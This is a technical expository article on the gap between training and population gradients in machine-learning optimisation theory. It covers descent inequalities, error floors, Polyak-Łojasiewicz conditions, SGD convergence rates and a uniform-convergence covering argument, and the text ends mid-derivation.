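# The gap between training gradients and population gradients: how it is bounded and how it enters convergence guarantees

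## Training gradients, population gradients and the gap between them

Most machine-learning models learn by some form of gradient descent. A model has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss function scores how badly the model does on a given example. Training repeatedly changes the parameters a little in a direction that lowers the average loss on a finite set of examples. The aim, however, is a low loss on new examples, such as the next email for a spam filter or the next scan for a diagnostic model. The slope that training follows therefore differs somewhat from the slope of the average loss on new examples, and a mathematical guarantee about the model's performance on new data has to account for this difference, called the gradient gap.

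### Definitions and a running example

Write w for the parameters, a vector of d real numbers, and f(w; z) for the loss on an example z of the model with those parameters. The training set S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ, independent draws from a single distribution. Two averages of the loss matter:

F(w) = E[f(w; z)]

F_S(w) = (1/n) · [f(w; z₁) + … + f(w; zₙ)]

The population risk F is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution. The training risk F_S, which many papers call the empirical risk, is the average loss on S. Unlike F_S, which is a finite sum, F can't be computed exactly because the distribution is unknown. The notation follows Lei (2023), *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, and much of the literature since.

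The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of F at w. It points in the direction of F's fastest increase, and its length (norm) ‖∇F(w)‖ is the slope in that direction. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w with w − η∇F_S(w), and a training run repeats this T times. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, instead uses the gradient computed on one example or a small batch. The Hessian ∇²F(w) is the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives. It describes the curvature of F, or how the gradient changes with w.

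The gradient gap at w is the vector ∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w), or its norm where only the size matters. The Hessian gap is the matrix ∇²F_S(w) − ∇²F(w), measured in operator norm. Because the matrix is symmetric, this norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which equals the largest difference between the curvatures of F_S and F along any one direction.

A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

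‖∇F(w) − ∇F(w′)‖ ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all w and w′.

The curvature then lies between −L and L in every direction, so the gradient at one point approximates the gradient at nearby points. A point is stationary if the gradient there is zero, and approximately stationary if it is small. Minima are stationary, but so are maxima and saddle points, where the function rises in some directions and falls in others. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a stricter notion, the second-order stationary point, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue. This excludes ordinary saddles, but not every degenerate one.

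A small example, simple enough to solve by hand, will serve throughout. Let the loss be f(w; z) = ½‖w − z‖², let z follow the normal distribution N(μ, I), with mean μ and independent coordinates of variance 1, and take d = 100 and n = 10,000. Training here amounts to estimating the unknown mean μ. The population risk is ½‖w − μ‖² + 50, with its minimum at μ. Write z̄ for the average of the n training examples. The gradients are

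∇F(w) = w − μ and ∇F_S(w) = w − z̄.

Both Hessians are the identity matrix, so L = 1 and the Hessian gap is zero. The gradient gap is μ − z̄ at every w, which is the negative of the sample mean's error.

### The gap at a point fixed in advance

Suppose we choose w before drawing any data. Let gᵢ = ∇f(w; zᵢ) − ∇F(w) be the deviation of the i-th example's gradient from the population gradient. Each gᵢ has mean zero because the population gradient is the expectation of the per-example gradient. The gradient gap is the average of the gᵢ, so it also has mean zero.

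For its size, expand the square:

E‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖² = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ E⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩.

The examples are independent, so whenever i and j differ the expected inner product factors into ⟨E gᵢ, E gⱼ⟩, which is zero. Only the n terms with i = j survive. Each equals σ²(w) = E‖∇f(w; z) − ∇F(w)‖², the variance of the per-example gradient, and so

E‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖² = σ²(w)/n.

In the running example, each of the 100 coordinates has variance 1, so σ² = d = 100 and the expected squared gap is d/n = 0.01. The typical norm of the gap is √(d/n) = 0.1, and it varies little between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.007.

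The calculation needs a finite variance, which may not hold in deep learning. Experiments by several groups suggest that the gradient noise in neural-network training can have heavy tails, meaning that very large deviations are not rare. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, assume only that the p-th power of the deviation has a finite mean, for some p between 1 and 2. Their bound on the gap has two parts. The first reflects how sensitive the training algorithm is to its data, and is zero when w does not depend on the data. The second is of order n^(−(p−1)/p), which is the familiar n^(−1/2) at p = 2 and n^(−1/3) at p = 1.5. With 10,000 examples, the factor is about 0.046 at p = 1.5, compared with 0.01 under finite variance.

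### Why the calculation fails at a trained w

The gap matters most at the point w where training ends, and that w depends on all n examples that define F_S. Each deviation gᵢ then depends on all n examples through w, so the deviations are no longer independent and need not have mean zero, which invalidates both steps of the calculation.

The running example shows the dependence clearly at the training minimum, w = z̄. The per-example gradients there are z̄ − zᵢ, and they sum to exactly zero for every training set, which independent draws from a continuous distribution would never do. The training gradient is therefore zero, and the whole gap is the population gradient, z̄ − μ, which has norm about 0.1. The gap is no larger at z̄ than at any other w, but that is a special property of this loss, for which the gap does not vary with w.

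Where the gap varies between parameter settings, training can end at settings where it is large. Suppose a model has one parameter, the per-example slopes have standard deviation 1, and n = 10,000. The gap at any fixed setting then has standard deviation 0.01. Suppose also that there are a million settings with independent gaps, each with a population slope of 0.04. At a setting chosen in advance, the training slope has about a 3 in 100,000 chance of being zero or below. Among the million settings, about 32 will have such a slope. A search that stops only when the training slope is no longer positive ends at one of these, where the gap is at least 0.04, or four standard deviations.

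The effect can be much worse than a factor of four. Areces, Duchi and Sommers (2026), in *Finding a stationary point of a stochastic convex problem*, construct a case in which the gap at a training minimum does not shrink with more data. They fix an infinite list of directions, none of which is too close to the others. Each example is an infinite string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each direction, and each digit is 1 with probability 1 − δ. An example's loss stays at zero until w has moved a distance of 1 along some direction whose digit is 1, and from there it rises with slope 1. With n examples and infinitely many directions, some direction is certain to have all n digits equal to 0. The training risk is flat along that direction, so a point just past distance 1 is a training minimum with zero training gradient. The population gradient at the same point has norm 1 − δ, where 1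 is the largest slope these losses allow. This holds at every sample size, although at a differentiable point fixed in advance the typical gap is at most 1/√n. The construction relies on infinitely many directions and on kinks in the loss, which L-smoothness forbids. Still, it shows that the fixed-w calculation does not by itself bound the gap at a point chosen using the training data.

*Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains that the law of large numbers applies to a model's losses if the model is fixed before the examples are drawn, because the losses are then independent. It does not apply if the model is fitted to those same examples, but it applies again when the fitted model is evaluated on new ones. For a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the average over m new examples differs from the population risk by more than ε is below 2·exp(−2ε²m). With 10,000 new examples and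 ε = 0.02, this is less than 1 in 1,000. The bound no longer holds once the model is tuned on the new examples, because they have then become training data.

A holdout set is used to check a model after training. Proving a guarantee before training requires one of three approaches. Uniform convergence bounds the gap at all parameter settings in a region at once. Stability arguments show that replacing one example barely changes the trained model. One-pass training uses each example for only one gradient step, so the example has not influenced the parameters at which its gradient is computed.

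### The loss gap is a different quantity

It is tempting to suppose that if F_S and F are close in value, their gradients must be close too. They need not be. Let w be a single number and let

F_S(w) = F(w) + ε·sin(w/ε²).

Suppose the training loss is F_S(w) = F(w) + ε sin(w/ε²), where F is the population risk. The two losses never differ by more than ε, but their slopes differ by (1/ε)·cos(w/ε²), which reaches 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the losses stay within 0.01 of each other while the slopes are up to 100 apart. If F(w) = ½w², whose only minimum is at 0, then F_S has more than 300,000 local minima between −100 and 100. Gradient descent on F_S from w = 50, with small enough steps, stops almost immediately, at a population risk of about 1,250.

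Real training risks are better behaved than toy functions, but they can show the same effect. In *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017) point out that classical bounds on the loss gap allow the training risk to have many local minima, where gradient descent can get stuck. Jin and colleagues start from the same observation and ask how large a loss gap an algorithm can tolerate. Their algorithm averages the training risk over randomly shifted points, which smooths out the shallow minima created by sampling. It finds an approximate second-order stationary point of F, with gradient below ε, provided that the loss gap is at most of order ε^1.5/d. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm with a polynomial number of evaluations can tolerate a larger gap. In high dimension, the loss gap must therefore be very small.

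Smoothness limits how far the two quantities can come apart. Let h = F_S − F, suppose |h| ≤ ν everywhere, and let F_S and F both be L-smooth, so that h is 2L-smooth. Moving a distance s from w in the direction of ∇h(w) raises h by at least s‖∇h(w)‖ − Ls². No rise can exceed 2ν, and the choice s = ‖∇h(w)‖/(2L) then gives

‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ √(8Lν).

The sine wave avoids this limit only because its curvature reaches 1/ε³, which is a million at ε = 0.01. The square root weakens the bound. With L = 1, a loss gap of 0.01 still permits a gradient gap of 0.28, and a loss gap that shrinks like n^(−1/2) guarantees only that the gradient gap shrinks like n^(−1/4). At a fixed w, the gradient gap actually shrinks like n^(−1/2), which is a good reason to bound it directly.

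A loss gap can also be large for reasons that do not affect the gradient. In the running example, the training risk at its minimum fluctuates by about 0.07 from one training set to the next, only because some samples are more spread out than others. This shifts the whole curve up or down without changing any gradient.

### Why nonconvex theory measures gradients

For convex losses, which have no local minimum that is not also a global one, the natural target is the population risk itself. Let ŵ be the trained parameters and w* the minimiser of F. Lei splits the expected excess risk into two parts:

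E[F(ŵ) − F(w*)] = E[F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] + E[F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w*)].

The term F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ) is the loss gap at the trained point. The term F_S(ŵ) − F_S(w*) is the optimisation error, which compares the trained model with the best one on the training data. For a convex loss, enough training makes this error arbitrarily small.

For a nonconvex loss, such as that of a neural network, this comparison with w* is out of reach. Finding a global minimum of a smooth nonconvex function is NP-hard in general, as Chen and colleagues recall, and Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, add that one typically cannot even verify that a given point is a global minimum. What one can prove is weaker. If F_S is L-smooth and η ≤ 1/L, a step of gradient descent lowers F_S by at least (η/2)‖∇F_S(w)‖². A nonnegative loss cannot fall by more than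 its starting value F_S(w₁) in total, so at least one of the T steps starts from a point with

‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≤ 2F_S(w₁)/(ηT).

With a starting risk of 2, η = 0.1 and T = 4,000, the norm of the training gradient is at most 0.1 at some step. The argument works for any smooth loss, however many bad minima it has, but it does not show how low the loss gets.

The guarantee concerns gradients, so the passage to the population has to go through gradients as well:

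‖∇F(w)‖ ≤ ‖∇F_S(w)‖ + ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖.

*Generalization Guarantees of Randomized Block Coordinate Descent for Nonconvex Learning* (Hu and Wu, 2026) uses a squared version of the same split, averaged over all training steps. Hu and Wu, like Lei, call the gradient gap the "generalization error", a term that elsewhere means the loss gap. Longer training shrinks the training gradient but not necessarily the gap, which can leave the bound with an error floor, a level below which it cannot fall.

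Gruntkowska, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broximal Alignment for Global Non-Convex Optimization* that a small gradient is worth rather little, because a stationary point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle, and because the gradient norm sometimes stays level or even rises towards the end of long training runs of modern models. Their alternative uses no gradients and minimises the loss over a whole ball around the current point at each step. They acknowledge that each step can be as hard as the original problem, so for now the method is a way to study nonconvex functions and not a substitute for gradient descent.

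The more usual remedy is an extra assumption on the population risk. Under gradient domination there are constants c > 0 and α between 1 and 2 such that

F(w) − F(w*) ≤ c‖∇F(w)‖^α for all w,

and a small population gradient then does imply a population risk near its minimum. The case α = 2 is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The running example satisfies it exactly, with c = ½: at the training minimum the population gradient of about 0.1 corresponds to an excess risk of ½ · 0.1² = 0.005. Foster and colleagues list nonconvex problems whose population risk satisfies some version of the condition, among them matrix factorisation and certain networks with one hidden layer, though sometimes only near a minimum and usually under assumptions on the data distribution.

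## Writing the gap into a convergence proof

The triangle inequality is enough to compare the training gradient with the population gradient at a single point. A convergence proof for the population risk, however, has to follow the parameters through T steps, each of which uses the training gradient. The textbook proof for gradient descent still works with one added term for the squared norm of the gap between the two gradients.

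### The descent inequality

Run gradient descent on the training risk, w_{t+1} = w_t − η∇F_S(w_t), with η ≤ 1/L, and suppose that the population risk F is L-smooth. Write e_t = ∇F_S(w_t) − ∇F(w_t) for the gradient gap at step t. An L-smooth function lies below a parabola drawn through any of its points:

F(w′) ≤ F(w) + ⟨∇F(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖².

Put w = w_t and w′ = w_{t+1}. The displacement is −η∇F_S(w_t), so

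F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − η⟨∇F(w_t), ∇F_S(w_t)⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖∇F_S(w_t)‖².

Because η ≤ 1/L, the factor Lη²/2 is at most η/2, and therefore

F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) + (η/2)·[‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² − 2⟨∇F(w_t), ∇F_S(w_t)⟩].

Expanding the square in ‖e_t‖² = ‖∇F_S(w_t) − ∇F(w_t)‖² shows that the bracket equals ‖e_t‖² − ‖∇F(w_t)‖². This gives the main inequality:

F(w_{t+1}) ≤ F(w_t) − (η/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² + (η/2)‖e_t‖².

A step is guaranteed to lower the population risk if the gap is smaller than the population gradient. If the gap is larger, the inequality no longer rules out an increase. The derivation uses no probability and holds for every training set, however strongly w_t depends on it, so the only statistical problem is bounding ‖e_t‖ along the training path.

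In the running example, the inequality holds with equality at η = 1. One step then moves any starting point to the sample mean z̄, where the population risk is 50 + ½‖e‖², and the right-hand side equals the same value.

The condition η ≤ 1/L is a problem for deep networks, whose loss is in general not L-smooth over the whole parameter space for any L, because its curvature can grow without limit as the weights grow. The derivation needs smoothness only between w_t and w_{t+1}, so a constant that holds in the region training visits is enough. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves a weight-dependent smoothness bound for the training risk of feedforward networks with smooth activation functions. In a network with k layers, the gradient changes between two points by at most the distance times a polynomial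 of degree 2k − 2 in the weight norms at both points. Gradient descent then converges if the step size is small enough for the current weights, but the guaranteed rate is slow, with a bound of order T^(−1/k) on the smallest squared training gradient over T steps. With ten layers, halving that bound takes about a thousand times as many steps. The theorem covers only the training loss, so a population guarantee would still need a bound on the gap at all the weights training reaches.

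### The error floor

Add up the main inequality over t = 1, …, T. The population risks cancel except for the first and the last, and the last is at least inf F, the lowest value F can approach. Dividing by ηT/2 gives

(1/T)·Σ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 2(F(w₁) − inf F)/(ηT) + (1/T)·Σ‖e_t‖².

The optimisation term 2(F(w₁) − inf F)/(ηT) shrinks as training goes on, but the average squared gap may not, so it is the error floor of the bound.

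Suppose the running example starts at distance 10 from the true mean, with an excess risk of 50, and η = 0.1. The optimisation term is 1,000/T and the floor is d/n = 0.01 on average, so the optimisation term takes 100,000 steps to fall to the floor. Further steps can at best halve the bound. More data lowers the floor.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved an inequality of this kind for any gradient method whose updates have a systematic error, or bias. Their main applications are methods that compress gradients or estimate them from loss values, but the gradient gap can be treated as a bias in the same way. They also showed that the floor is tight. If the bias is a fixed vector b, the method can stop only where ∇F = −b, and the squared gradient norm there is exactly ‖b‖². The running example is such a case because its gap is the same at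 every w.

Their assumption, ‖b‖² ≤ m‖∇F‖² + ζ², lets the bias grow with the true gradient, and the floor is then ζ²/(1 − m). With ζ = 0 and m below 1 the floor disappears, because the bias shrinks with the gradient and never exceeds it in norm. The gradient gap usually fails this condition. At a stationary point of the training risk the training gradient is zero, so the gap there has the same norm as the population gradient. The condition with ζ = 0 and m < 1 then holds only if the population gradient is also zero at that point. For most problems, sampling moves the stationary points at least a little, so some floor remains.

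### The two-step route

The other way to reach a population guarantee is to prove convergence on F_S first and add the gap afterwards. If every per-example loss is nonnegative and L-smooth, the textbook argument bounds the average of ‖∇F_S(w_t)‖² by 2F_S(w₁)/(ηT). Since ‖a + b‖² ≤ 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², it follows that

(1/T)·Σ‖∇F(w_t)‖² ≤ 4F_S(w₁)/(ηT) + (2/T)·Σ‖e_t‖².

Both terms have an extra factor of 2, so in the running example the floor rises from 0.01 to 0.02. This factor comes only from squaring, so the plain triangle inequality for a single output doesn't have it.

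The two-step route has an extra factor of 2 in its bound, but it works with any optimiser that has a convergence theorem for the training risk, and the proof doesn't depend on the optimiser's details. It also identifies a usable output. The direct route guarantees that some step has a small population gradient, but we can't tell which one because population gradients can't be computed. With the two-step route, we can compute the training gradients, pick the step where they are smallest, and account for the gap at that step. Because this choice depends on the training data, the bound on the gap must hold at a data-dependent point.

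The direct route does better where the proof has to track the population risk itself, as it does under gradient domination.

### From a small gradient to a low risk

A bound on the population gradient does not by itself stop the population risk from growing. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example with the Huber loss, which is |x| outside the interval from −1 to 1 and a parabola inside it. If the method follows the true slope minus 2, then from any starting point above 1, each update uses the slope 1 − 2 = −1 and moves x further to the right. The loss grows for ever, yet the true slope never exceeds 1 and stays within the floor that a bias of 2 allows. A training risk made of nonnegative losses cannot fall for ever, so a drift of this kind must eventually stop, but the gradient bound does not limit how far it goes.

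Gradient domination, F(w) − F(w*) ≤ c‖∇F(w)‖^α, excludes such cases. Most of the optimisation literature writes the case α = 2, the PL condition, as ‖∇F(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(w) − F(w*)), so that c = 1/(2μ). Foster and colleagues write μ for c itself, so a large μ is bad in their convention and good in the usual one, which applies from here on. (This μ has nothing to do with the true mean in the running example.)

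Under PL, the term −(η/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² in the main inequality is at most −ημ(F(w_t) − F(w*)). Write Δ_t = F(w_t) − F(w*) for the excess risk. Then

Δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)Δ_t + (η/2)‖e_t‖².

Each step multiplies the excess risk by 1 − ημ and adds a small amount for the gap. If ε is the largest gap along the path, the added amounts form a geometric series whose sum is at most (η/2)ε²/(ημ), and so

Δ_{T+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)^T·Δ₁ + ε²/(2μ).

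The floor on the excess risk is ε²/(2μ), whatever the step size. In the running example μ = 1, so the floor is ½‖e‖², which averages 0.005. This is exactly the excess risk at the training minimum, so the bound is tight in the limit. From an excess risk of 50 with η = 0.1, the contracting term falls below 0.005 after 88 steps, whereas the general gradient bound needed 100,000 steps to reach its own floor.

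Foster and colleagues obtain the same kind of result without following the path at all. Their Proposition 1 (2018) covers any output ŵ of any algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set,

F(ŵ) − F(w*) ≤ 2c·(‖∇F_S(ŵ)‖^α + E sup_w ‖∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)‖^α + C·(log(1/δ)/n)^(α/2)),

where C depends only on the range of the per-example gradients. The idea is to apply gradient domination at ŵ, split the population gradient by the triangle inequality, and replace the gap at ŵ by the largest gap anywhere, which is close to its expected value with high probability. That replacement is what makes the result valid for a ŵ chosen with the training data. In the running example the gap term gives 2 · ½ · 0.01 = 0.01, twice the true excess risk, though the normal distribution has unbounded gradients and so falls outside the proposition's last term.

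If the training gradient and the largest gap are both of order 1/√n, the excess risk is of order c₁/√n for α = 1 and c₂/n for α = 2. The α = 2 bound shrinks faster with n, but its constant can be larger. Foster and colleagues study generalised linear models, in which a fixed curve turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a prediction. For these models, c₁ depends on the size of the parameter region, while c₂ grows like the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. If c₁ = 1, c₂ equals that inverse, and n = 10,000, the α = 1 bound is smaller whenever the eigenvalue is below 0.01, which is common in high dimension.

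The proposition requires only the population risk to satisfy the condition, so it can still apply when F_S has extra local minima. For the generalised linear models, the proof that F satisfies the condition assumes that some w* in the region gives the true conditional mean of the label. The condition has less theoretical support for neural networks. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, point out that the known results for wide networks establish PL only in a ball around the initial weights.

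### Minibatch noise and the gap

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) follows the gradient on one randomly drawn example z_i. That gradient differs from the population gradient for two reasons:

∇f(w_t; z_i) − ∇F(w_t) = [∇f(w_t; z_i) − ∇F_S(w_t)] + e_t.

The bracket is minibatch noise, which has mean zero over the random draw of i. The gap e_t is the same whichever example the algorithm draws. Suppose the noise has variance at most σ². Repeating the derivation and averaging over the draw, the cross terms with the noise vanish and

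E[F(w_{t+1})] ≤ F(w_t) − (η/2)‖∇F(w_t)‖² + (η/2)‖e_t‖² + (Lη²/2)σ².

The noise term has a factor of η² and the gap term has a factor of η. After summing over T steps, the noise contributes Lησ² to the average squared gradient, which we can make arbitrarily small by reducing the step size. The gap contributes the same floor as before. Ajalloeian and Stich find the same split under PL, where the floor is (ζ² + ηLσ²)/(2μ) and only the σ² term depends on η.

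At any one step the noise is far larger than the gap. In the running example, a single-example gradient deviates from the training gradient by about 10, and the gap is 0.1. Over k steps, the noise vectors partly cancel and their sum has length about 10√k, but the gap vectors all point the same way and add up to 0.1k. The two sums are equal at k = 10,000, which is n, the number of draws in one pass through the data, so the gap dominates the accumulated error after about one pass.

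### SGD on a general nonconvex loss

Lei (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Optimization for Nonconvex Learning*, carries this through for SGD with step sizes of order 1/√t. Theorem 7 assumes that each per-example loss is L-smooth, that the minibatch noise has variance at most σ², and that √η_t·‖∇f(w_t; z)‖ stays below a constant G₀ for every example, which lets the gradients themselves grow like t^(1/4). With high probability, and up to constants and logarithms, the average of ‖∇F(w_t)‖² weighted by step size is at most

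dσ²/n + L(σ² + G₀²)·(1/√T + L²√T·d²/n²).

The proof takes the two-step route. The term with 1/√T is the optimisation error of SGD on the training risk. It falls more slowly than the 1/T of full gradient descent because the step sizes must shrink to suppress the noise. The other two terms bound the squared gap and come from a uniform convergence bound that holds for all parameters in a ball of radius R. Ignoring logarithms, that bound on the gap has two parts, one of order √(d/n) times the typical size of the per-example gradients and one of order LR·d/n. Squaring the first part gives dσ²/n.

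The part with R produces the term that grows with T, because the ball has to contain every iterate and the iterates can wander outwards. Starting from w₁ = 0, the parameters at step t are minus the sum of all the updates so far. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the training-gradient part of that sum has squared norm at most

(Σ η_k)·(Σ η_k‖∇F_S(w_k)‖²).

With step sizes 1/√t, the first factor is about 2√T. The optimisation bound controls the second factor, which grows only logarithmically. The noise part of the sum adds at most logarithmic factors. So R² is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, and squaring LR·d/n gives the growth term √T·d²/n².

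Lei and Tang (2021), in *Learning Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Nonconvex Objectives*, had already bounded how far the iterates can travel. They combined that bound with a weaker uniform bound, of order LR·√(d/n), so their growth term was √T·d/n. The main improvement in the 2025 theorem is the change from d/n to d²/n², which greatly affects how long training can run under the theory.

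### When to stop

The optimisation term falls with T and the growth term rises, so the bound is smallest at an intermediate number of steps. Ending training there, before the training gradient is as small as it could be, is called early stopping. In the 2021 analysis, the terms 1/√T and √T·d/n balance when T is of order n/d, and the bound on the squared population gradient is then of order √(d/n). In the 2025 analysis, 1/√T and √T·d²/n² balance when T is of order n²/d², and the bound is of order d/n.

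Take L = 1, d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, with all constants and logarithms set to 1.

| Steps T | Optimisation, 1/√T | Gap, d/n | Growth, √T·d²/n² | Sum, 2025 | Growth in 2021, √T·d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.00003 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 10 |

The earlier analysis stops at 1,000 steps, with a squared gradient norm of about 0.03. The newer one continues to a million steps, where each of its three terms is 0.001 and the earlier bound is useless. A squared gradient norm of 0.001 means a gradient norm of about 0.03.

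These stopping times are also short compared with a full pass over the data. A thousand steps use at most a thousand of the million examples. More generally, n/d steps are always less than one pass, and n²/d² steps exceed one pass only when n is larger than d². Within the first pass, a method can use each example just once, and then the proof needs no gap term. The theorem also assumes that d is much smaller than n, which excludes networks with more parameters than training examples, where n²/d² is below 1.

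Early stopping may not be necessary. Lei and Tang ran SGD for 200 passes on three small classification datasets, with a nonconvex loss and step sizes 5/√t, and averaged the results over 100 repetitions. The training gradient kept falling and the gap kept growing, as the theory predicts, but the gradient on held-out data stayed steady, even at 200 passes. The gap's growth in these experiments was too small to do visible harm. In the running example, the iterates settle at z̄ and never leave a bounded region, so the gap does not grow at all. The growth term in the theorem covers the worst path that the assumptions allow, so it is only weak evidence that a particular model needs early stopping.

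The stopping time depends on the schedule of step sizes mainly through their sum. Tong and colleagues show this for SGD with gradient noise whose tails may be as heavy as those of a lognormal distribution. Their bound contains the factor

1/Ση_t + (1 + Ση_t)·(d + log(1/δ))/n,

which is smallest when Ση_t is about √(n/d), or 32 in the numbers above. Step sizes 1/(2√t) reach that sum after about 1,000 steps. Step sizes 1/(2t) would need about 3 × 10²⁷, because their sum grows only logarithmically. The resulting rate is √(d/n), as in 2021, since Tong and colleagues use the older uniform bound. Heavy tails add a further factor, exp(2(log(T/δ))^(1/β)), where a smaller β allows heavier tails. For β = 2, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01 this factor is almost 900, which swamps a rate of 0.03 unless the noise scale is very small.

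Hu and Wu instead remove the noise by updating one randomly chosen block of parameters at a time with the exact training gradient for that block. Every step then lowers the training risk, which bounds the training gradient, so their theorem assumes neither bounded gradients nor bounded noise variance. It gives a rate of order d·log n/n for step sizes t^(−θ) with any θ between 0 and 1, whereas Lei's analysis of SGD gives a worse rate for θ below ½. With slowly decaying step sizes and K blocks, the required number of steps approaches the order Kn/(d·log n). Ordinary gradient descent is the case K = 1 and needs about 72 steps in the example above. Each step uses all million examples, so the total is about 72 million per-example gradients, compared with one million for SGD.

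The two-step route also works for other optimisers. Lei combines the uniform bound with existing convergence theorems for SARAH and Spider, two methods that use earlier gradients to correct the noise in the current one. When L = σ = 1, both methods bring the population gradient norm to order √(d/n) in expectation with about (n/d)^1.5 gradient evaluations. In the example, this is about 32,000 evaluations, compared with a million for SGD.

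### SGD under the PL condition

Lei's Theorem 10 adds PL for the population risk and a bound G on every per-example gradient, and takes step sizes η_t = 2/(μ(t + 1)). Up to logarithms, the excess risk of the last iterate is at most of order

G²/(μ√T) + d·V/(nμ) + LG²/(Tμ²),

where V is an average over the run of the mean squared per-example gradient, with more weight on later steps. Here the proof takes the direct route. It applies the smoothness inequality to F, and the gap enters as (η_t/2)‖e_t‖², exactly as in the derivation for gradient descent. Multiplying the inequality at step t by t(t + 1) makes the excess risks cancel in the sum. The term G²/(μ√T) then comes from the accumulated minibatch noise, d·V/(nμ) from the gap, and LG²/(Tμ²) from the curvature of F along each step.

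The bound has no term that grows like a power of T. Step sizes proportional to 1/t have a sum of order log T, so with bounded gradients the iterates move a distance of at most order log T, and the uniform bound grows only logarithmically with the radius. With L = G = V = μ = 1 and the same d and n, the noise term and the gap term are both 0.001 after a million steps. If μ is 0.01, both are 0.1. The gap term is also smaller when the model fits the training data well. For a nonnegative L-smooth loss, the squared gradient norm on an example is at most 2L times the loss on it, so V is small if the later iterates have low training risk.

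Earlier results of order d/n needed stronger assumptions or more steps. Lei and Tang assume that the training risk satisfies gradient domination for every possible training set, and reach d/n, up to logarithms, after about n steps. Tong and colleagues assume PL for both risks and also need about n steps. Hu and Wu, like Lei in 2025, assume PL only for the population risk. They choose T of order n², which would be 10¹² steps here. By their bound, however, the optimisation term, log T/√T, matches a gap term of order d/n after roughly (n/d)² steps.

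A condition other than PL can also lead to a low risk, at a worse rate. Lei's Theorem 9 assumes that the population gradient always points at least partly away from the minimiser:

⟨w − w*, ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ α(F(w) − F(w*)), with α > 0.

The proof tracks the distance to w* instead of the risk, so the gap enters through the inner product of e_t with w* − w_t. This makes the bound depend on the first power of the gap, not its square. The excess risk is therefore of order √(d/n), which is 0.03 in the example, and the stopping time is again n/d.

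All of these rates count parameters, which may overstate the difficulty of a problem. Vary, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension*, prove a bound under PL in which an effective dimension replaces d. For large enough n, the expected excess risk is at most

(4β/μ)·(optimisation error on F_S) + 8·tr(H⁻¹Σ)/(μn).

The matrix βH bounds the curvature of the per-example losses, and Σ bounds the covariance of their gradients. The proof uses the stability of the algorithm where the other proofs use the gradient gap. In the running example, H and Σ are both the identity, so the trace is 100 and the last term is 0.08, sixteen times the true excess risk. If the gradient variance in the j-th coordinate were 1/j² instead, the trace would stay below 1.65 for any number of coordinates.

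*Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) gives dimension-free excess-risk bounds of order 1/n² for SGD and for exact minimisation of the training risk, under specific conditions. The running example cannot meet those conditions, because the excess risk at its training minimum averages exactly d/(2n).

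## Bounding the gap at every parameter setting at once

Most of the rates in the previous section contain d/n or √(d/n), which come from uniform convergence bounds over a ball of parameter settings. Such a bound must hold at the worst setting in the ball, so it can be much larger than the gap at the trained model. The usual proof is a covering argument, which replaces the infinitely many settings in the ball with a finite list.

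### The covering argument

Let w range over a ball of radius r around the origin, and let every per-example loss be L-smooth. Suppose also that the per-example gradients are sub-Gaussian with parameter τ, meaning that at any w in the ball and in any single direction, the deviation of ∇f(w; z) from ∇F(w) has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation τ.

Begin with one setting w and one direction, given by a unit vector u. The component of the gap along u is an average of n independent deviations, so

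P(⟨u, ∇F_S(w) − ∇F(w)⟩ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−ns²/(2τ²)).

The norm of the gap is its largest component along any unit vector. There are infinitely many unit vectors, but a list of 6^d vectors can include one within distance ½ of each of them. The gap's component along the listed vector nearest to its own direction is at least half its norm. So if the norm exceeds t, at least one of the 6^d components exceeds t/2.

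We can choose (3r/ε)^d points, called centres, so that every setting in the ball lies within distance ε of a centre. The number of centres is exponential in d because a ball of radius ε fills only a fraction (ε/r)^d of the full ball's volume.

The centres and directions together make (18r/ε)^d pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance that the gap exceeds t at any centre is therefore at most

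(18r/ε)^d · exp(−nt²/(8τ²)),

which equals δ when

t = τ·√(8(d·log(18r/ε) + log(1/δ))/n).

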